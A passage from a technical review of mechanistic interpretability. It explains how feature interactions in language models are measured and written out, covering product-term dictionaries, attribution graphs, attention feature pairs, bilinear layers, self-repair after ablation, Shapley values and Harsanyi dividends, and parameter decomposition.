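separately for each of the 300 positions in the lists. Multiplying out the square leaves only the products cᵢcⱼ**v**ᵢ**v**ⱼ for pairs of different features. This avoids storing a separate vector for every pair.

When Claflin trained everything together, the reconstruction error fell by 41%, from 0.275 to 0.162. However, the addition also included a new linear term, a weighted sum of the features with the same form as an ordinary dictionary, and this term accounted for most of the improvement. The linear term alone reduced the reconstruction's distortion of the model's predictions by 50.9%, the product terms alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding the products to the linear term gained only one percentage point. Claflin suggests that a much larger ordinary dictionary might learn some of the linear part, but reports no ordinary dictionary of the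 same total size, so the 41% does not measure what interactions contribute.

Another experiment used texts that varied in formality and emotion. Changing one learned interaction feature had an effect on the model's output that was not the sum of separate effects of formality and emotion (p = 0.027). This evidence is modest because the feature was the most sensitive of 7,500 candidates.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) added products of two and three features to dictionaries for four language models. In its main example, "Starbucks", an ordinary dictionary can either give the company its own entry, which hides any connection to coffee and stars, or use the entries for "coffee" and "star", which cannot distinguish the company from a text that mentions both. With a product term, the dictionary can keep both entries and represent their combination separately.

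They trained each dictionary with and without product terms, using three different methods of enforcing sparsity. All had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. The product terms increased the number of parameters by about 3% in GPT-2. They also measured how clearly single features match human categories by testing how well one feature could classify texts, for instance by news topic or programming language. The table shows averages over the three methods, and a perfect classification score is 100. Reconstruction errors are not comparable between models.

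| Model | Error, ordinary | Error, with products | Classification, ordinary | Classification, with products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 66.2 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 66.8 | 76.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 68.3 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.62 | 1.66 | 64.5 | 67.8 |

The product terms did not improve reconstruction, but they made single features better classifiers. Dictionary size does not seem to explain this, because the advantage appeared in dictionaries of 2,000 to 16,000 features. The advantage was much smaller for Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the four models that Koromilas and colleagues tested.

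The strength of the learned interaction between two features had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often they were active at the same time, so the interactions did not just record which features occur together. A language model rated 70,000 of the pairs and gave 12% of them a high score for matching a concept that combines the two features. Many of the remaining interactions may have no clear meaning.

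Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 towards combined concepts such as "Keystone", an oil pipeline from Canada, by adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" to the activations. Directions from their dictionaries worked better than those from ordinary dictionaries for 21 of 27 concepts. Because the intervention used only single-feature directions and left out the product terms, the result shows that training with product terms can improve the single-feature entries, but not that the model itself combines features through those products.

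So far, product terms have made some features easier to use, but there is no clear evidence that they reconstruct a language model's activations better than a larger ordinary dictionary would.

### How laboratories use dictionaries in 2026

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because simple linear classifiers were better at detecting harmful requests. The company nevertheless later released Gemma Scope 2. Two sets of dictionaries for the Qwen3 models appeared in 2026: Qwen-Scope and a set by He and colleagues at Alibaba, who used selected entries to steer the models towards refusing requests.

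Laboratories still train and publish dictionaries, though outsiders cannot tell from these releases how much a company relies on them to examine its own newest models. Many researchers now treat dictionaries as tools for exploring and debugging a model, and fewer expect them to list its true variables. An entry can be useful for exploring or debugging even if another training run would not find it. A list of entries is not enough to explain a computation, because one also has to know how the features in one layer affect those in the next.

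## Attribution graphs, attention and bilinear layers: interactions written out

In a language model, the effect of one feature on another usually depends on which other features are present. A transformer consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. Both add their results to a running total for each token, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for writing out how features affect one another on a single prompt.

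### Tracing one prompt

The method starts by training a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a large dictionary with few active entries, but it learns to compute an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a "replacement model".

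Ameisen and colleagues then adapt the replacement model to one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalization denominators. The attention patterns are the weights with which each token draws on itself and earlier tokens. The denominators are the numbers by which the model divides a layer's input to keep its size steady. They freeze both at the recorded values. They also add the transcoder's error on this prompt to each MLP output, so the adapted model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

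With these quantities frozen, everything between one feature and the next is linear. If an earlier feature s has strength aₛ, it contributes

Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

to the input of a later feature t. The weight wₛₜ adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer). The total input to t is the sum of these contributions, and t is active only if the total exceeds a threshold. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and the contributions Aₛₜ as edges.

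In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and another from "capital" to features that promote naming a capital. Both lead to "Austin". A more direct path also runs from the Dallas features to "Austin" without passing through the Texas features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

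### How much of the model a graph covers

Without frozen values or corrections, the replacement model is a much rougher copy of the original. The largest one built for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

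The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. They contribute to later features but have no inputs, so a path traced back to an error node ends there. In one representative graph, error nodes supplied about 20% of the input to the other nodes, weighted by importance. These gaps add up along a path, and only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt.

The graphs are also large, with millions of edges possible even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

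### Interactions at the threshold

Making the edges linear does not remove all interactions between features. The input to a feature is a sum, so before the threshold the interaction term I for any two earlier features is zero. Ameisen and colleagues point out what such a sum cannot do. Suppose h(m, n) is the input to a feature when the model adds m and n, and each number contributes separately. Then

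h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If both inputs on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the separate numbers.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, an intermediate feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and it promotes sums that end in 5. The feature's threshold produces this AND. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each digit contributes 1 and the threshold is 1.5. In this type of transcoder, a feature above its threshold keeps its full input as its strength, so the strength is 2 with both digits and 0 with only one, and I is 2.

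The graph would show two edges of 1 each, which correctly add up to 2. But removing either digit would switch the feature off, a loss of 2. The edges of an attribution graph therefore divide up a feature's input on one prompt, but do not in general give the effect of removing an input.

### Is frozen attention a mean field?

Freezing attention resembles fixing a mean field in that both replace something that depends on all the parts with a fixed background, which makes each part's contribution easy to calculate.

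However, the Hartree–Fock field is an average, so it is not exactly right for any particular arrangement of the electrons. A frozen attention pattern comes from the exact run of one prompt and already includes every interaction that shaped it. It therefore needs no self-consistent loop and causes no error on that prompt unless something changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare their adapted model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

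Koopmans' theorem is a closer comparison, because it leaves out how the remaining electrons rearrange when one is removed. An attribution graph similarly leaves out how attention would shift if a feature were missing. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed when they tested their graphs by changing features in the original model, so these tests could not detect such a shift. Even with attention fixed, the predicted and actual effects matched only roughly (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) one layer after a change, and the differences grew over later layers.

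Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 2.2 and 0. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Without the features responsible for the score of 2.2, both weights would be 0.5. A graph that freezes attention weights shows the first token's content arriving with weight 0.9, but has no edge for the features that raised the weight from 0.5.

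For some prompts, this missing part is the whole explanation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The frozen graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model selected that option. Ameisen and colleagues write that this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

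The method has nonetheless spread to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Both papers still freeze attention.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs

The score that softmax receives has a simple form. Call the token that is drawing information the query and the token it might draw from the key. Suppose a dictionary describes the residual stream as Σ aᵢ**f**ᵢ at the query and Σ bⱼ**f**ⱼ at the key, leaving out constants and dictionary error for now. The head multiplies the first vector by a matrix W_Q and the second by a matrix W_K, then takes the dot product of the results. If M stands for W_QᵀW_K, then up to a constant factor

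score = (Σ aᵢ**f**ᵢ)ᵀ M (Σ bⱼ**f**ⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (**f**ᵢᵀM**f**ⱼ)

Each term involves one feature at the query and one at the key. If we remove feature i from the query and feature j from the key, separately and together, the formula for I gives exactly aᵢbⱼ(**f**ᵢᵀM**f**ⱼ). So the terms in the sum are the interaction terms, and there are no interactions among three or more features. The constants add terms that depend on a single feature, and dictionary error adds terms we can't label.

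In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) compute these terms and list them by size. In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" in roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, and only when calculating the scores. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

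The model's answers about whether a banana is yellow or red depend on such pairs more directly. In one group of heads, which leads towards the answer "yes", "yellow" at the query and "banana" at the key raise the score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In a second group, which leads towards "no", the signs are reversed. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the query-side input to these heads, the model's answer changed from "yes" to "no". The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

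Several pairs can act at once. When the aunt's name was Mary Sue, one pair matched "Mary" with "the word after Mary", and another matched names of aunts with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt", were weak. Kamath and colleagues call even this a drastic simplification, because other pairs contributed too.

Listing the pairs explains a score but only partly explains the attention pattern, because a token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. To identify which heads were responsible for each edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer, which meant that the effects of features through the MLPs were no longer linear. In the question about the war, they found that the heads attended to features marking the correct answer, but because of error nodes they could not fully trace how the model had produced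 those features.

### Reducing the number of pairs

With 100 active features at each of two tokens, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for those tokens alone. Reading only the largest terms can mislead, because large positive and negative terms may cancel. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) found heads in GPT-2 whose behaviour depends on the balance between positive and negative pairs, and left describing such cases to future work.

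A better choice of directions shortens the sum. Any matrix M has a singular value decomposition, which turns the score into

Σ σₘ (**u**ₘ·**x**)(**v**ₘ·**y**)

where **x** and **y** are the residual streams at the query and the key, the **u**ₘ are at right angles to each other, and so are the **v**ₘ. Each query direction now interacts with only one key direction. Natural orbitals do the same for two electrons. In the smallest GPT-2 model, a head needs at most 64 terms of this kind, compared with 589,824 pairs of coordinates.

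These directions need not mean anything to a person. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when they do. They trained a small model with 20 features in 10 dimensions, in which one head had to respond to a single pair of features. The head ended up with one large singular value, whose two directions matched the features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all 20 pairs matched. Franco and colleagues also proved that the match is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly over all directions, and approximate if they overlap only a little. Nobody knows the true features of GPT-2 and Pythia, so there they tested whether only a few of the terms account for a score, as should happen if the directions match features. They found evidence that this is so.

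Another way to shorten the sum is to count the dimensions a head uses for one property. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare keys that match the query in some property with keys that do not, and count the dimensions in which the two cases differ. Each head in Llama 3.1-8B has 128 dimensions. Heads that pick out list items of a requested category used one dimension for each of five categories, such as fruits or animals.

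Other heads had to find which box an object was in, given nine objects and nine boxes. Two or three dimensions encoded the object's place in the order, and nine or ten encoded its identity. Exchanging both parts between two boxes moved most of the attention from one box to the other. In the first experiment, exchanging the five category dimensions moved only some of the attention, so those heads also use something outside those dimensions. The method cannot identify it, because the researcher has to specify each property in advance.

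Lee and colleagues also trained single heads on artificial data with two unrelated properties. If the head had enough dimensions for both, each component of a property interacted only with its counterpart. If it had too few, components of one property interacted with components of the other. Superposition can therefore add pair terms that have no meaning in the task. Lee and colleagues suggest that softmax makes this compression possible because its output depends mostly on the highest score.

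In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) calculate what each dictionary feature contributes to queries and keys in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, using only the models' parameters. The dot product of one feature's query vector and another's key vector gives the weight of the pair. This weight is approximate because Liu and Deng normalize each feature by itself, whereas the model divides by the size of the whole residual stream. Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text, so the weight of a pair can also change with the distance between the tokens.

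Training can reduce the number of connections too. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a model further so that its tokens attended to fewer others. Across ten attribution graphs, the model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than an ordinary GPT-2 to cover 90% of the effects between features. Each pair of tokens can still involve many pairs of features.

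### Bilinear layers

In an MLP, the nonlinear function usually prevents an exact expansion into pairs. Many current language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two linear functions of the input after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) study what happens without that function. Each hidden neuron then computes

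(**w**·**x**)(**v**·**x**)

where **x** is the layer's input and **w** and **v** are lists of weights. Every output of the layer is a weighted sum of such products, so it has the form

**x**ᵀQ**x** = Σᵢ Σⱼ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where Q is a table with one entry for each pair of inputs. This is exact for every input, whereas an attribution graph is exact only on its own prompt. The terms with i = j are squares of single inputs, and adding constants to the two factors also allows terms that are linear in one input.

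Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, one can make Q symmetric, and a symmetric table has eigenvectors **e**ₘ at right angles to each other, with real eigenvalues λₘ. In terms of these,

**x**ᵀQ**x** = Σ λₘ(**e**ₘ·**x**)²

All products of different directions have disappeared, but the interaction between the original inputs has not. For an AND of two inputs that are 0 or 1, the output is x₁x₂, and the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½:

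x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

When only one input is present, the two squares cancel. The same algebra removed the ionic terms from the stretched hydrogen molecule. In both cases, the new directions do not interact with each other, but each is a mixture of the original parts.

Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. In one example, which they chose for its clarity, an output feature becomes active when a negation such as "not" coincides with features that promote negative words, and it promotes positive words instead. Its table has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual strength, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active.

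Image classifiers need very few of their eigenvectors. A classifier of handwritten digits has 512 for each digit, and keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 detect its top stroke in two positions and then its lower part. In another test, where the correct answer was known in advance, the network had to recognize images that resembled either a particular image of a 1 or its photographic negative. One eigenvector, which looked like that image, was enough, because squaring gives the same result for a strong match with the image and a strong match with its negative.

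In language models, the approximation is rougher. Pearce and colleagues measured how well a few eigenvectors predicted the strength of dictionary features, when active, in three models with up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two, most features exceeded 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to 56% of the variance, so two eigenvectors can still leave much of a feature's variation unexplained.

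The result also depends heavily on the dictionary. In a separate test with two eigenvectors, training the dictionary 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two dictionaries with similar reconstruction error, the usual measure of quality, can therefore differ greatly in how simple the interactions behind their features appear.

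Leaving out the nonlinear function slightly worsens performance. Trained on the same amount of data, a bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, the standard gated design. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same (1.337 and 1.336). *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers fall further behind in some settings, and proposes a function intended to close the gap while keeping the weights readable.

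Deployed models have not adopted bilinear layers. According to the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), gated MLPs remain the default, and a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch. However, Pearce and colleagues converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing its nonlinear function. Its loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same amount of ordinary training, and the gap was still shrinking when they stopped.

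### Whether the pairs are few enough to read

For a single behaviour, the published counts suggest that the interactions are often few enough to read. Attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B used between one and ten dimensions for each property that Lee and colleagues examined, and two eigenvectors roughly capture the behaviour of many features in a bilinear language model. But in both cases a substantial part remains unexplained. Even a few directions can involve many dictionary features, since each direction may overlap with all of them. Nobody has yet written out a readable list of interacting pairs that accounts for everything a language model does, even on one prompt.

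Interactions between pairs of features are also not enough to describe a whole transformer. The table shows how many features can appear together in one interaction term if nothing is frozen.

| Operation | Features in one interaction term |
|---|---|
| Attention score, before softmax | Up to 2 |
| Attention weight, after softmax | Any number |
| Normalization | Any number |
| Standard or gated MLP | Any number |
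| One bilinear layer | Up to 2 |
| Six bilinear layers in a row | Up to 64 |

Softmax is the mildest of these nonlinearities, because the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' attention weights is the difference between their scores, which involves only pairs of features. But the head then multiplies each weight by the content it copies, which adds at least one more feature to the product.

The last row follows because each bilinear layer doubles the largest number of features a term can contain. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) builds transformers entirely from bilinear layers and a form of attention without softmax. These transformers perform comparably to standard ones on language. Every interaction in such a network has an exact coefficient, but the full table of coefficients is too large to write out for a deep network. The paper instead stores one small table per layer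 and uses these tables to calculate properties of the whole network.

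## Removing several parts at once

In a bilinear layer, one can read the interactions from the weights. In most networks, one has to measure them by removing parts separately and together and comparing the results. When researchers did this with attention heads in language models, performance often fell much less than one would expect from the heads' separate contributions.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

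Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". The researchers measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other one. This equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3% of them.

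Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average output over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that the head was copying a name, but not which name.

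Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.18, even though each makes a large direct contribution to it. Other heads had changed their behaviour. Some that had contributed little before now copied the name, and Wang and colleagues labelled eight of them backup name movers. Two "negative" heads normally lower the score of the right name, but one now lowered it less and the other raised it.

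An appendix gives enough measurements to calculate the interaction term I for the two negative heads. These measurements come from running the 26-head circuit without the model's other heads.

| Negative heads in place | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4.07 |
| First only | 3.13 |
| Second only | 3.27 |
| Both (the whole circuit) | 3.10 or 2.62 |

For the whole circuit (the last row), the paper's main text implies a score of 3.10, but its appendix implies 2.62. One negative head alone lowers the score by 0.94, and the other alone lowers it by 0.80. If these effects added, the circuit would score 2.33 with both heads, so I is either 0.77 or 0.29. Either value means that the heads partly duplicate each other. If the whole circuit scores 3.10, removing one negative head raises the score by at most 0.17, while removing both raises it by 0.97.

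The effects of other parts of the same circuit nearly add. The heads that steer attention away from "John" carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. Reversing the position signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, reversing the name signal alone lowered it to 1.77, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The separate drops add up to 6.32 and the joint drop is 6.71, so I is −0.39, or 6% of the joint drop. Wang and colleagues fitted all six of their measurements of this kind with one term for each signal and no product term, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference.

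### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages it to develop spares. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared each layer's direct and total effects. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the model's top answer while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect also includes the resulting changes in later layers.

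For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because a removal also deprives later layers of information they may need. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, which researchers call self-repair. The direct effect is comparable to an estimate from Koopmans' theorem, which holds the remaining orbitals fixed, while the total effect also includes the later layers' response, which corresponds to orbital relaxation.

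Some of the repair comes from a later attention layer that contributes more than before. The rest comes from late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lower it less when an earlier layer no longer promotes that answer. Suppose one component adds x to the score and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the first then lowers the score by only 0.3x, even though the model has no backup component for it.

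Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

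Part of the effect is a side effect of normalization. Before computing its final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides everything that remains by a smaller number, S′. The score then changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

In an invented example, the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in length hides almost 40% of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to normalization on average, a figure they treat as a rough indication. The size of the effect depends on how one removes the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, the stream shrank on 91% of the tested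 tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

A few neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP layer, but they differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Adding a fixed set of backups to a circuit diagram therefore cannot describe self-repair.

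Nobody has fully explained why self-repair happens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream may act as a draft of the answer, with each layer reducing the error that remains. Under this hypothesis, if one head's contribution is missing, a later head that can make it will do so. Neurons in the mean-field experiment similarly fitted whatever the frozen network had not, but they did so during training. Rushing and Nanda support their hypothesis with a head in GPT-2 medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input. However, some heads that perform very basic operations, such as copying information from the previous token, do not seem to be repaired.

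### Why single removals mislead

Removing one part at a time can make a part look less or more important than it is. The table shows three ways an output of 1 can depend on parts A and B. The last two columns are explained below.

| Output | Loss from removing one part | Loss from removing both | Dividends of A, B and the pair | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, −1 | ½, ½ |
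| ½A + ½B | ½ | 1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½ |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ½, ½ |

In the first row the parts are redundant, so removing either one alone makes it seem that neither matters. In the last row the parts work only together, so removing either one eliminates the whole output, and the two losses add up to 200% of it.

The error is tolerable for some purposes. Rushing and Nanda point out that a search for the heads in a circuit only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones. Repair is usually incomplete, and importance varies so widely between heads that even a large underestimate seldom changes which heads are selected. Heads near the borderline can still be misclassified.

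Removing parts one after another without putting them back causes a different problem, because the loss attributed to each part depends on the order. Wang and colleagues started with the whole circuit at 2.62. Removing the three name movers lowered this to 2.11, and then removing six backups lowered it to 0.81. In this order, the name movers account for a loss of 0.51 and the backups for 1.30. In the opposite order, the backups would probably seem to matter much less, since they contribute little while the name movers are in place.

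### Shapley values and Harsanyi dividends

The Shapley value avoids this dependence by averaging over every order in which the parts can be added. One starts with no parts, adds them one at a time, and credits each with the change it causes. For "A or B", whichever part comes first gets the full 1, so each gets ½ on average. Each part also gets ½ for the other two outputs in the table, so the Shapley value cannot distinguish redundant parts from parts that work only together.

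Harsanyi dividends keep these cases apart. They are the terms of the interaction expansion defined earlier, measured from the state with no parts in place. A group's dividend, d(S), is what the group S adds beyond the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. In terms of dividends, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ d(S)/|S|

where the sum runs over every group that contains i, and |S| is the number of parts in the group. With 3.10 for the whole circuit, the negative heads have dividends of −0.94 and −0.80, and the pair has a dividend of 0.77. Their Shapley values are −0.555 and −0.415. These add up to the right total, −0.97, but no longer show that the heads overlap.

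Dividends give a short description of parts that work only together, but a long one of redundant parts. If an output requires all of ten parts, only the group of ten has a nonzero dividend. If any one of the ten is enough, all 1,023 possible groups have a dividend of 1 or −1. Starting from the intact network and describing the effects of removals reverses this. The redundant case then has a single term, for the removal of all ten, and the joint case has 1,023. A network with both kinds of structure may have no short description either way.

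### Finding large interactions with few tests

Measuring every interaction is rarely feasible, but if only a few are large, far fewer tests are enough to find them. *SPEX* (2025) finds the large interactions between words in a language model's input by masking many different combinations of words and recording the output each time.

One of its example sentences is "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model rates how positive a review is, and gives this sentence 0.9. The rating is 0.2 without either "never" or "fails" alone, and 0.6 without both (the ratings are invented). Removing one word lowers the rating by 0.7 and removing both lowers it by 0.3, so I is 1.1. Scores for single words would not show that the two negatives cancel.

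*SPEX* uses the expansion that O'Donnell and Tan describe, in which each word is +1 or −1 and every term is a product of words. An example with three words, which have eight possible masks and eight terms, shows how a few tests can be enough. On the four masks where x₃ = x₁x₂, the terms x₃ and x₁x₂ always have the same value, so testing only those masks gives the sum of their weights but not each weight separately. All eight weights pair up like this, giving four sums. If most weights are close to zero, few sums contain more than one large weight. Another set of masks pairs the weights differently, and comparing the sums from the two sets shows which terms have the large weights. The number of tests needed then depends mainly on how many terms have large weights, and much less on how many terms are possible.

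*ProxySPEX* (2025), a follow-up, describes *SPEX* as the first robust method of this kind to handle about 1,000 input features. Both papers cite evidence that the outputs of trained networks have few large terms, most of them involving few inputs. *ProxySPEX* also cites theoretical work on a "staircase" in learning, in which networks use low-order terms to learn higher-order ones. If interactions among many inputs usually build on interactions among fewer, a search for the larger ones can start from the smaller ones. This would not work for an XOR, which has no smaller interactions to build on.

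The same calculation would work for attention heads, but redundancy makes it harder. If any one of ten heads is enough to produce the output, and each test removes each head with probability ½, then on average only one test in 1,024 removes them all, and the rest leave the output unchanged.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then comparing the scores. The scores stayed close when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched step by step for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the scores differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the normal logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them.

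### Choosing parts that interact less

Researchers can also look for parts that interact less, much as natural orbitals shorten the list of determinants. In 2024, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, proposed the Local Interaction Basis. It describes each layer's activations with new directions and drops those that hardly affect later layers. It aligns the rest with the singular vectors of the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each activation in one layer affects each activation in the next. If the step between two layers were linear, each direction in one layer could then affect just one direction in the next, but real layers are not linear, so some interactions remain.

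The researchers compared these directions with principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. The new directions interacted more sparsely in a network trained on modular addition and in a small image classifier. In language models, they did not substantially improve sparsity or interpretability. This may be because a basis cannot have more directions than the space has dimensions, so it cannot separate features in superposition.

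Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ **u**_c**v**_cᵀ + Δ

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, which measures how far the layer's input extends along **v**_c and writes that amount along **u**_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns. The remainder Δ, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact. Because only the weights have to add up, one subcomponent can read an animal direction and another an attribute direction without counting the activations twice.

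The method has gone through three versions since the start of 2025. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarizes the first two. In the attribution-based version, each component covered all the weights of the network, and training kept only the components with the largest estimated influence on each example. The stochastic version introduced the smaller subcomponents and trained a second network to predict each subcomponent's causal importance for a given input. This is a number g between 0 and 1 that is zero if removing the subcomponent on that input does not change the output.

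### Surviving the worst removal

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds on the earlier stochastic version. During training, both versions multiply each subcomponent by a number m between g and 1 and penalize any change in the output. A subcomponent with a g of 1 stays as it is, while one with a g of 0 can be set anywhere from complete removal to full strength. The stochastic version chose m at random. The 2026 version adds an adversary, an algorithm that adjusts all the values of m to do as much damage as possible. Other penalties keep the total importance low and discourage subcomponents that many inputs need.

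The output has to stay the same under every combination of removals because removing all the unused parts together is too easy a test. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to a score and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed both would count them as unused, even though removing either one alone changes the score. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, a decomposition with a separate component for each training input. Each component reproduces the model's output on its input but has nothing to do with how the model works. Using only the matching component would give perfect results, but the decomposition would fail once the components for other inputs were also switched on.

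The decomposed model was a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition allotted 38,912 subcomponents to its 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 of these were ever important. On an average token, the model used 205 of those 9,972, or about 2%. The table shows the loss without the remainder Δ, and how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents in place | Loss | Share of training |
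|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unused ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unused ones removed | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The supposedly unused subcomponents therefore still matter somewhat when all of them are removed at once. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary scored 10% by the same measure, though it replaced the activations of only one layer in a much larger model.

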